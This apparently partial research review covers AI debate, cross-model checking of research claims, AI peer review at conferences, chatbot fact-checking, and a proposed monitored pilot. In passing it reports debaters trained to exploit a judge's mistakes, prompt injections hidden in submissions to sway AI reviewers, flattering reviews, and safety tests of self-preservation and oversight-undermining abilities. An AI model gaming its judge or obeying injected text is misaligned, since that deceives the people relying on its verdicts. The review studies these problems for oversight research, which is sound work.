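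AI debaters did better a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used a similar set-up. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive one.

| What the judge had | AI judge right | Human judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 54% | 78% |
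| Two models arguing for opposite answers | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | Not tested |

The debaters gave the judge facts that the judge lacked, and the software prevented them from inventing those facts. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. When human judges still got the answer wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had chosen weak quotations.

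More persuasive models made the judge more accurate when they had an opponent, but less accurate when they argued alone. This is a reason to be wary of a well-written report that nobody has challenged.

The last row of the table matters most for checking research. An AI judge that could read the story did far better than one that had only two models' arguments about it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found the same on three tasks in which the article was hidden from the judge. Debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all of them did best with the article itself. A checker that can open a cited paper should therefore do so before using a debate about it.

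### Debaters who are only more capable

Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, including tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than when it answered alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. The weakest judge did worse after a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

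In this study, debate always led to more accuracy than consultancy, but not always more than a judge working alone, so Quanta Magazine's report that debate always led to more accuracy is only partly right. Consultancy is easy to beat when the researchers make the consultant defend a wrong answer half of the time.

In a more realistic comparison, the model chose which side to argue. A judge who heard only that model was convinced about as often when the model was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers, but also led to slightly more false alarms, in which the judge rejected a right answer.

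Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a format closer to an ordinary cross-check. One model solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, reads the solution and may agree or disagree. A weaker judge then sees the problem, the solution and both arguments, and decides whether the solution is right. The table compares the judge's scores with and without the critic. Each score is the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones.

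| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points, could be chance |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points, could be chance |

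For the three pairs that benefited, the critic reduced false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false alarms about the same. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail.

In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less after the critic gave its opinion, and tended to repeat that opinion as if it were evidence. Because both problems occurred in the same pairs, and there were only five pairs in total, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

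A single critique gave most of the benefit and cost less, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Both models in each pair came from the same developer, so a useful critic doesn't have to come from another company. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether one from another company would have been better.

These tasks have answers that software can verify. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used factual claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, and neither had a private source to quote. About half of the study's 507 participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

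Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single consultant. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the debate percentages correspond to about 90 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing between two statements. These judges also started below 50%, so guessing at random would have raised their score.

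A vote among several people after the debate gave 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another before giving a final answer did not improve the result.

AI judges had mixed results. The table shows their accuracy before and after reading the debates.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
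| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate, and a skilled argument for the wrong side could mislead them. Khan's judges knew almost nothing about the story, so they could learn a lot from two debaters who knew it.

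### What sways a judge

The length and order of arguments can sway a judge regardless of which side is right. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favoured longer arguments, so they capped each debate at 900 words. They also had each debate judged twice, once in each order, because some judges favoured whichever side came first or second. In Kenton's experiments, this preference was often stronger in debates than in other formats. Swapping the order didn't change average accuracy there, so randomising it may be enough when only the average matters, but the order could still decide the verdict on a single claim.

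A judge may also favour a debater from its own model family, much as single checkers have been found to favour their own output. Kenton and colleagues suspected this when two Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest, but did not test it.

Human judges have other weaknesses. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models tried to persuade people of true and false answers. The models were no better at persuading unsure people of true answers than of false ones. False answers were relatively less successful with people who were already confident of the truth. However, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which readers did worse with a convincing but wrong explanation than with no help, and retrieved passages were a safer aid.

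A judge's confidence after a debate helps predict whether the judge is right, especially when the debaters had to quote a source. In Khan's experiment, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. In Carro's experiments, which had no verified quotations, people were at least 85% confident in only 28% of their judgments, and 75% of those were right. Sending the unsure cases to an expert would therefore have worked well in Khan's experiment but left many errors in Carro's.

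A judge's weaknesses matter more when the debaters are trained. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another experiment, debate training reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with ordinary AI feedback. As far as the pilot's organisers would know, two commercial models prompted to check each other have had neither kind of training.

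### Debate in fact-checking systems

DebateCV, a fact-checking system published in 2026, has two models argue for and against a claim before a moderator, which is also a model. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, an untrained moderator tended to choose a neutral verdict even when the evidence was decisive. Training the moderator on artificial debates corrected this.

The drift toward neutral verdicts is easy to understand, since two competent arguments can make a settled question look open. If a person looks into every neutral verdict, the moderator saves little work. If the system flags only the claims that the moderator calls false, a false claim with a neutral verdict gets through as if the moderator had called it true.

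GAVEL, another system from 2026, requires the debaters to attach evidence to each part of a claim. Software confirms that the cited passages exist and contain the quoted words, and a model then selects the relevant evidence and gives a verdict. This applies Khan's quotation check to real fact-checking. The check would not have stopped the error about veganism and the prank website, where the quotation was genuine but irrelevant to the claim. The GAVEL paper notes the same limitation. GAVEL also uses one model for every role, so the debaters and the judge could misread a passage in the same way.

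PROClaim replaces the single judge with three from different model families and searches for more evidence during the debate. The three judges disagreed on about half of the claims and tended to make different errors, though the tests used small samples. With that much disagreement, a majority vote could correct some individual judges' errors, but many verdicts would depend on which models were on the panel.

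### When both models hold the same false belief

In most of these experiments, the researchers ensured a dispute by supplying a right answer and a wrong one and telling each debater which to defend. Nobody assigns sides when one model checks another's research report. If the critic makes the same error as the model that wrote the report, it will agree with the false claim, and the judge will see no objection.

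Suppose a report's generator makes 100 false claims and the critic accepts half of them. The judge hears debates about only the other 50. If it decides those correctly 88% of the time, as Khan's human judges did, it catches 44 errors. The other 56 get through, 50 of them without any debate. The judge's accuracy covers only disputed claims, so it can't be used as the detection rate of the whole procedure.

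One remedy is to order the critic to dispute every claim. Suppose a report has 950 true claims and 50 false ones, and the judge decides 88% of disputes correctly, whether the claim is true or false. The judge catches 44 of the 50 errors but also rejects 114 true claims, so only 28% of the claims it rejects are false. Even 44 is too high if the models believe some of the false claims themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, so the critic would make its weakest case against those claims.

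The judge may hold the false belief too. Irving and colleagues feared this from the start, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Carro and colleagues simulated this by instructing AI judges to hold a false general belief about each topic. The judges then read debates in which one side argued for the truth, and all three still got at least 80% of the claims wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. A belief set by a prompt may be harder to correct through debate than one from training, because the model may treat it as an instruction to follow.

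## Pilots and deployed systems

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, is the closest real example of the proposed pilot. AI systems did most of the work on the papers, models from three developers reviewed them, and human experts read the highest-scoring papers.

### AI reviewers at a conference for AI-led papers

The Agents4Science conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reviewed the other 253, following the same instructions and scoring each paper from 1 to 6 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, 2025). The 79 papers whose scores averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The programme committee considered the AI and human reviews and accepted 48 papers.

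| Reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the expert's score, on the 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.48. The models partly agreed on which papers were better, but disagreed widely about how good they were. The correlation doesn't measure shared errors, because two accurate reviewers' scores would also correlate.

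How the organisers calibrated the reviewers may explain the gap in generosity. They tested the reviewers on papers from ICLR, a large AI conference, and refined the instructions to raise the correlation with human scores. But correlation does not depend on the overall level of the scores. A reviewer that scored every paper two points higher than the human reviewers did would correlate perfectly with them, and would still push many weak papers over a fixed cut-off.

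A paper that got a 6 from Gemini needed only a 3 from each of the other two models to reach a human expert. The distances in the table suggest that many papers passed too easily. The highest possible score was 6, so if Gemini scored nearly all of the 79 papers higher than the expert did, the experts' average can't have been much above 3.3. The models would then have passed many papers that the experts scored below 4.0.

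The distances are a poor guide to which model is the best reviewer, because they cover only papers with high AI scores. This selection favours papers that the models overrated. A model that gave every paper a low score would also appear to agree with the experts if they rated most of the papers poorly.

No human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Some of them may have deserved acceptance, and rejecting those would be a false alarm. If the committee would have accepted 5% of the 174, the models wrongly rejected about nine papers and passed 84% of the acceptable ones (48 of 57). If it would have accepted 30%, they wrongly rejected about 52 and passed only 48% (48 of 100). The conference's results fit either case because human experts reviewed only the top papers, where they could find false acceptances but not wrongful rejections.

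Some of the AI reviews identified real problems. In one submission, all three models found mismatches between the abstract and the content, including conflicting claims about which gene best predicted the outcome. In another, a model found that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. A reviewer can find either error by comparing parts of the same paper.

Other reviews were flattering, especially Gemini's. One called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human reviewer of that paper suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable results.

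The organisers also ran an automated check on the references. Software extracted each title, searched the web for it and flagged the reference if nothing matched. About 44% of submissions (111 papers) had no flagged references. Some of the rest may also have contained only genuine references, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the bibliography. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of genuine references, a paper with 30 of them would have a 45% chance of at least one flag. The organisers give no false-alarm rate for this check.

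Another program searched the submissions for prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a document to influence an AI system that reads it. It found two papers that tried to manipulate the reviewers, and the conference accepted neither. The program could have missed better-hidden attempts. Any checker that reads a generator's text could be manipulated in the same way.

Authors disclosed which models they had used, so the conference's data could also be used to test whether models favour papers written by their own family. GPT models had helped to write 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Claude and Gemini models had helped with 33.3% each. GPT-5 therefore reviewed many papers that GPT models had helped to write, but Bianchi and colleagues don't break down the scores by the model that wrote the paper. Other researchers could do this, because the organisers published the reviews and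 the review prompts, according to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*.

In Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, participants describe two problems that reviewing the text alone may not solve. The economist Min Min Fong says the AI working on a study of car towing kept giving the wrong date for a change in San Francisco's rules. Fong found the error by opening the original source. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed submissions, found the papers technically correct, "but they were neither interesting nor important", so a checker that looks only for errors would pass them.

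### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest trial of AI reviewing took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference with more than 30,000 initial submissions. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one AI review, labelled as such, and at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation. The system produced all of them in less than a day for under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

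The system examined each paper in five stages: how it framed the problem, how clearly it presented the work, whether the evaluations were sufficient, whether the methods were correct, and how significant the contribution was. It could run Python code in the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, checked its own draft for unsupported claims and omissions, and revised it. People inspected the output of the first stages for an initial 30% of the papers before the system processed the rest.

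The conference invited authors and committee members to rate AI and human reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Only 2,009 of these were about AI reviews, so they covered at most 9% of the AI reviews the conference issued. People who responded may also have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

Respondents rated their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and being thorough (0.48). But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38) and to contain technical errors themselves (0.22). A checker that finds more errors and raises more false alarms would produce this pattern. Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

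Of the committee members who rated AI reviews, 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Almost as many, 46.6%, agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. This is some evidence that people and AI notice different things, but only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

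These opinions can't be converted into a detection rate. Respondents can report an overlooked point only if they noticed it or read about it in another review, so an error that everybody missed does not count against the AI. A detailed criticism may get a high rating even if it is wrong, particularly when checking it would take hours. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, and most had expected those reviews to be useful.

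Biswas and colleagues measured detection directly by having a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, as in similar tests of reviewers. A judge model then decided whether each review mentioned the planted error. The table compares the full system with a single prompt that asked for a review.

| Kind of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
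|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The full system missed 36% of the errors. Some of its lead over the single prompt may come from extra computation, since it used eight stages rather than one. The later stages also dropped some errors that an earlier stage had caught. The significance stage found 82 of the 154 errors of the type it checks for, but only 69 appeared in the final reviews. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, but the survey suggests they were a problem.

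Neither the survey nor the benchmark measures how well the system checks AI-written research, because the AAAI papers were not selected for being written by AI. AI agents make some mistakes that may be less common in human work, such as attributing a number to the wrong experiment. A system developed for conference papers may not check for them.

ICML, another AI conference, offered authors AI feedback before the submission deadline. According to ICML, Google's Paper Assistant Tool commented on about 4,500 papers in January 2026, taking around 30 minutes for each, and only the authors saw the comments. False alarms should do less harm here, because authors know their own paper and can quickly dismiss a mistaken criticism. But ICML also evaluated the programme by surveying authors.

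When an AI model judges the quality of reviews, it may favour AI reviews more than people do. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude's reviews with those of well-paid experts who had worked for a Harvard reviewing service. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all the pairs, which included 134 human reviews. Three former journal editors preferred it 87% of the time. The editors saw only ten pairs, so the gap could be due to chance, but a bias in GPT-5.5 towards model-written text would also produce it.

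Earlier comparisons were more mixed. King and Worthington cite one in which human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, and another in which two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

A randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference, should avoid some of the weaknesses of a voluntary survey. NeurIPS randomly assigns each paper that a participating reviewer handles to one of three conditions: no AI, a language model with minimal guidance, or the same kind of model access with more structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews, assess the quality of each review without knowing which condition it came from. The conference also records all of the reviewers' prompts and the model's responses.

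Random assignment prevents careful reviewers from mostly choosing the same condition. Hiding the condition from the area chairs prevents their expectations about AI from affecting their assessments. The results will still apply most directly to reviewers and authors who agree to take part, and an area chair's assessment isn't a count of the errors found. The experiment also tests whether AI helps people review, not how well one model checks another's work. NeurIPS does not appear to have published any results by 5 December 2026.

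### Nine AI adjudicators and one rejected paper

Newsroom America carried an item from the newsletter *The Cat Anomaly* about nine AI systems that had acted as adjudicators for a research paper. After reading assessments written by other AI systems, all nine recommended accepting the paper, although a scientific conference had rejected it. The headline called the AI systems' recommendation the wrong answer.

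The original study has been hard to trace because the item's summary names neither the study nor the conference. The item is tagged with a researcher, Yuxiang Wei, and the Georgia Institute of Technology, but the tags don't show who ran the test or how. The item is therefore weak evidence even about the single paper it describes.

If the account is accurate, nine AI systems can agree with one another and disagree with a conference, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens. If the same systems had unanimously accepted 100 papers, the conference might have rejected five of them or 60, and a newsletter could have carried the same story about one paper in either case. Writers also tend to choose striking cases.

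The rejection doesn't prove that the adjudicators were wrong, either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) lists ten criteria that conferences use. Only one of them, whether the paper reports everything it should, has a fairly reliable right answer at the time of the decision. Reviewers can partly check five others, including technical correctness. For the remaining four, including novelty and significance, nobody can establish a right answer at that point. A conference may also reject a sound paper because it doesn't fit the programme.

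Models often make the same errors, and the nine adjudicators had also read other systems' assessments, so they may all have repeated a mistake from one of those assessments.

Showing an AI judge a paper's reviews can make its verdict more or less accurate. In a test on 15 papers, *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) asked models to predict a conference's decision on each paper, first from the paper alone and then with the text of its reviews. With the reviews, Kimi-K3's correct predictions rose from 5 to 11, but Inkling's fell from 10 to 7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 7 to 6. The sample is too small to rank the models.

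The source of the reviews also seems to matter. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries, criticisms and suggestions from human reviews, or had the models write their own. In most combinations of model and dataset, the models predicted the decision better from the human material, partly as expected, because human reviews influence the decision. But the models' decisions also didn't follow consistently from their own criticisms, so a sensible-looking review doesn't guarantee a well-founded verdict.

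Larger comparisons give a better idea of how informative an AI verdict on a paper is. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models' ratings of 300 ICLR papers with the conference's decisions. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, so their ratings contained some information about the outcome.

That information may be too weak to support a decision. If a conference accepts 30% of its submissions, a program that rejects everything agrees with 70% of the decisions. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several ways of reviewing papers with AI. Only one agreed with ICLR's recorded decisions more often than rejecting every paper did, and the difference was 0.3 percentage points. The best method scored 0.112 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect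 agreement. Models that are useful for pointing out specific errors may therefore be poor at deciding whether a paper should pass.

### One company's model reviewing another's draft

The Critique mode of Microsoft's Researcher agent is a cross-family check in a commercial product. According to Microsoft's product roadmap (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI's GPT usually writes the draft, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it for accuracy, completeness and citation integrity. On 4 August 2026, the roadmap still listed the feature as in development, although customers in an early-access programme could use it.

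Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* explains that the reviewing model checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report answers the request, and whether each key claim has a reliable citation. Critique is the default when the user leaves the model choice on "Auto". According to Microsoft's help page, an organisation's administrator must first allow the use of Anthropic's models.

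Microsoft's published measurements concern the quality of the final report. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* reports that Researcher with Critique scored higher than every other system compared on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot gets Critique and Council modes* reports a 13.88% advantage over a research system from the search company Perplexity that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Collab365's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher adds multi-AI critique and council* (2026) reports improvements in eight of the ten fields.

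The 13.88% is a relative difference. A scorecard of published claims, *R0049/2026-03-31/Q003-SRC05* (2026), gives Researcher's score as 57.4 points, which would put Perplexity's system seven points lower, at about 50.4.

The second model may not account for all seven of those points, because the two products may also search, select sources and write reports differently. To isolate the effect of cross-family review, Microsoft would need to compare three otherwise identical versions of Researcher: one with no review, one with a review by GPT and one with a review by Claude. Comparing the first two would show the value of a second pass, and comparing the last two would show whether it helps to use another company's model.

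A benchmark score for the finished report also doesn't measure how well Claude detects GPT's errors. Suppose the reviewer corrects ten false claims in a draft, introduces three new ones and adds a section the user had asked for. The score may rise because of the corrections, the new section or better presentation. Without a record of the draft and each change to it, nobody can calculate the detection rate or count how many correct claims the reviewer made false.

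The product's other mode, Council, gives users both models' full reports, so they have more of the information they need to notice an error. *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)*, Microsoft's notice to administrators, describes the accompanying summary as a short cover letter. A model writes that letter and could overlook or misdescribe a disagreement.

### Chatbots and claims in the news

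Full Fact began testing chatbots in February 2026, and its results show how different developers' models respond to the same false claim. Reporters put their questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. The chatbots made 39 major errors in the first five months, many of them about images and footage, particularly from breaking news such as the war between Iran and the US and Israel.

In some cases, models from different developers made the same mistake. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Models from the same three companies also accepted a fake image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission. A user who checked Grok's answer with ChatGPT would have got the same wrong answer and might have become more confident in it.

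In other cases, a second model would have given the user a warning. Grok said an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan was real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. All three were wrong, but a user who compared the answers would have seen that they disagreed.

Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all gave wrong answers about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed it in Tel Aviv, but matched it to a fire in a residential building in October 2024, and the Gemini model gave the same date. Someone looking for details on which two models' answers agreed could have wrongly concluded that the video showed Tel Aviv in October 2024.

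Breaking news is difficult for any checker that relies on search, because the correct explanation may not have been published yet. Full Fact asked the questions again after publishing its fact-checks. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then got it right, and some corrected answers cited the fact-checks. But two Gemini models were still wrong about the image of Earth. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, then wrongly claimed that he was not New York's mayor.

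A model's accuracy on a news claim can therefore depend on whether a human has already published the answer. If a pilot tested models on claims from last month's fact-checks, they might do well by finding those fact-checks, but could do much worse on the day a claim appeared.

An error rate can't be calculated from the 39 major errors without the total number of answers. If each error came from a different answer and Full Fact had put 100 claims to the five models, about 8% of the answers would have contained a major error. With 30 claims, the share would be 26%. Full Fact also chose the claims because it was already investigating them, so they are not typical of what people ask chatbots. Most of the errors it lists are false acceptances, but at least one is a clear false alarm, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated.

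OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used its developer interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images and videos themselves. Google responded that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. These objections may limit how far the results apply to ordinary users. However, Google ran its own test after Full Fact contacted it, by which time the models could probably find many of the published fact-checks.

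### Two developers test each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and each published its results on 27 August. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, the aim was to find blind spots in each company's internal evaluations. Cross-family checks rest on similar reasoning, but they check models' answers rather than companies' testing methods.

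The companies exchanged access to models and later shared their findings. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models (OpenAI, 2025). According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, testers used the developer interfaces with some safety filters relaxed so that they would not interfere with the evaluation.

Anthropic's tests, run in simulated settings, covered how readily a model flatters users, reports wrongdoing, tries to preserve itself or helps people cause harm (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). They also covered abilities that a model could use to undermine safety tests and human oversight. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 4 resisted attempts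 to get around their safety training, while GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse.

Each company ran its own tests on the other's models. A rival has less reason to overlook a fault than the developer does, and it may think of tests that the developer hasn't. But it has a commercial interest in the outcome, and it might soften its criticism if it expects the other company to test its models next. Because the companies used different tests, readers can't directly compare the two sets of results.

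The exercise tested behaviour because the companies wanted to know what the models might do when given the opportunity, including actions that would be dangerous outside a test. An evaluator can create a situation, such as a user asking for help with a crime, and decide in advance which responses are acceptable. To test how well a model checks research claims, someone has to establish the correct answers by reading the sources or repeating the analysis. A model could refuse every harmful request in a behaviour test and still misread a cited paper.

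## What a monitored pilot would have to measure

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a pilot in which models from different developers check each other's research claims while people measure what the checks catch and miss. The Agents4Science conference came closest, but no expert read the papers that its AI reviewers had scored low. Companies already sell such checks. IO+'s *New platform pits Claude, Chat GPT, and Grok against each other* describes Vera, a product in which Anthropic's Claude answers a question and OpenAI's GPT looks for inaccuracies in the answer. The design below is a proposal for the missing pilot, and the numbers in its examples are invented unless a source is given.

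### Arms of equal cost

The organisers would collect reports from at least two developers' models and compare six ways of handling each report.

| Arm | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| No check; the generator gets the extra money to improve its draft | Whether checking beats writing more carefully |
| The same model in a fresh session | What a second look adds |
| One different model | What a different model adds |
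| Two different models | Whether another checker is worth its price |
| Software with fixed rules, then a different model | What mechanical checks add |
| A person without AI | How AI checking compares with human checking |

Unequal spending can make these comparisons meaningless. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper for about 30 cents, while the commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 and found fewer errors. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their multi-agent reviewer used models from three companies, so its lead over any single model reflects the combination of models as well as the reviewer's design.

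The budget should include the time people spend investigating flags. Suppose each arm has $100 per report and reviewers earn $60 an hour. The person working without AI gets 100 minutes. A model that costs 30 cents leaves enough money to investigate nine flags at ten minutes each. A checker that raises 15 flags therefore has to rank them, and each false alarm in the top nine uses up ten minutes of review. People would also have to examine the remaining flags to score the arms, but that is a cost of running the pilot and should not come out of the $100.

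Checkers only read the reports, so all of them can review the same ones. Each developer's model should also both write and check reports, which was not the case in Song's experiment. Suppose model A finds 50% of the errors in its own reports and 55% of those in B's, while B finds 65% of A's errors and 60% of its own. If only A had written reports, the whole rise from 50% to 65% could have looked like the benefit of using a different model. Testing all four combinations shows that B is the better checker, by 10 points on average. Self-checks average 55% and cross-checks 60%, so using a different model accounts for only 5 of the 15 points.

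### What fixed rules can take over

Some questions about a claim have exact answers, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the cited document. Asking a language model such a question adds a chance of error for no benefit. Software with fixed rules gives the same result every time, and a programmer can find and fix a faulty rule. A model's mistake is harder to trace because it could come from the prompt, the retrieved page or the training. This is a good reason to let software settle whatever it can and ask the model only narrower questions, such as whether a passage supports a claim.

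But software can reject a claim only under rules that someone thought to write, and a fabricated health claim on a respectable-looking website may break none of them. The software also needs a third verdict, "unresolved", for cases such as a paper it can't download.

According to *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a passing check certifies what the software checked, which may not be what the author meant, and no procedure can decide in general whether the two match. The paper's framework therefore has each tool translate the claim into formal terms independently, and splits an ambiguous claim into its possible readings. In a small trial, the tools refuted one reading of a claim and proved the other, so a checker that picked one reading without reporting the ambiguity could have returned either verdict.

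The pilot's organisers should record which claims the rules settled and include some of those claims in the human audit. Otherwise nobody would notice a rule that regularly passed bad claims.

### Records that make the checks comparable

Each checker should receive the same report, the same sources and the same written definition of an error. The organisers should save its verdicts before it sees anyone else's, since even a second look can remove much of the disagreement between models. They should also hide which model wrote the report. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, Bowman and colleagues hid the models' identities from the Claude judge, but in rare cases a model identified itself in its output. Removing names won't disguise a familiar style, so the organisers could ask the checker to guess the author after giving its verdicts.

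The log should record which model answered each request. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. After protests, Anthropic said it would make these safeguards visible (Willison, 2026). A pilot that checked AI research could have recorded the weaker model's misses as Fable 5's.

UT Austin's lecture on AI-written code describes a procedure that could be used for any exchange after the first verdicts. The reviewer can read the work but not change it. It numbers its findings and marks each as a blocker, an improvement or a minor point. The model that wrote the code must answer every finding exactly once, by fixing the problem, rejecting the finding with evidence, investigating it or acknowledging it. If the two models still disagree about a blocker when they reach the limit on rounds,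 a person decides, because running out of rounds doesn't make the work correct.

Two rounds would probably be enough for the pilot. The organisers should use the first verdicts as the main measure of detection and score the exchange separately.

Chang and Zhang add that people should judge every claim any checker flags and record which checkers flagged it. If people examined only the claims two checkers agreed on, they would lose the information needed to estimate how many errors both checkers missed.

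### Estimating the errors that nobody flagged

Suppose two checkers, A and B, review 1,000 claims and flag 100 of them between them. People examine the flags and confirm 80 errors.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 30 | 30 |
| A missed it | 20 | Unknown |

The other 20 flags were false alarms, so 80% of the flags were right. But this doesn't show what share of the errors the checkers found. That share could be anywhere from 8% (80 of 980), if all 900 unflagged claims were wrong, to 100%, if they were all right.

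The overlap between the checkers narrows the range. B found 30 of the 60 errors that A found. If B were equally good at finding the errors that A missed, the 20 it found would also be half of those, so another 20 would remain and the total would be 100. The mathematician George Pólya proposed this estimate for two proofreaders in 1975, as Klazar (2025) explains in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. If the proofreaders find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the total is about *ab* / *c*, which here is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

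Pólya's estimate assumes that the proofreaders work independently. Chang and Zhang replace this with the weaker assumption that the checkers' finds are not negatively correlated, meaning that an error which A finds is at least as likely to be found by B as one which A misses. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping, and call it capture-recapture. For two checkers, the result is

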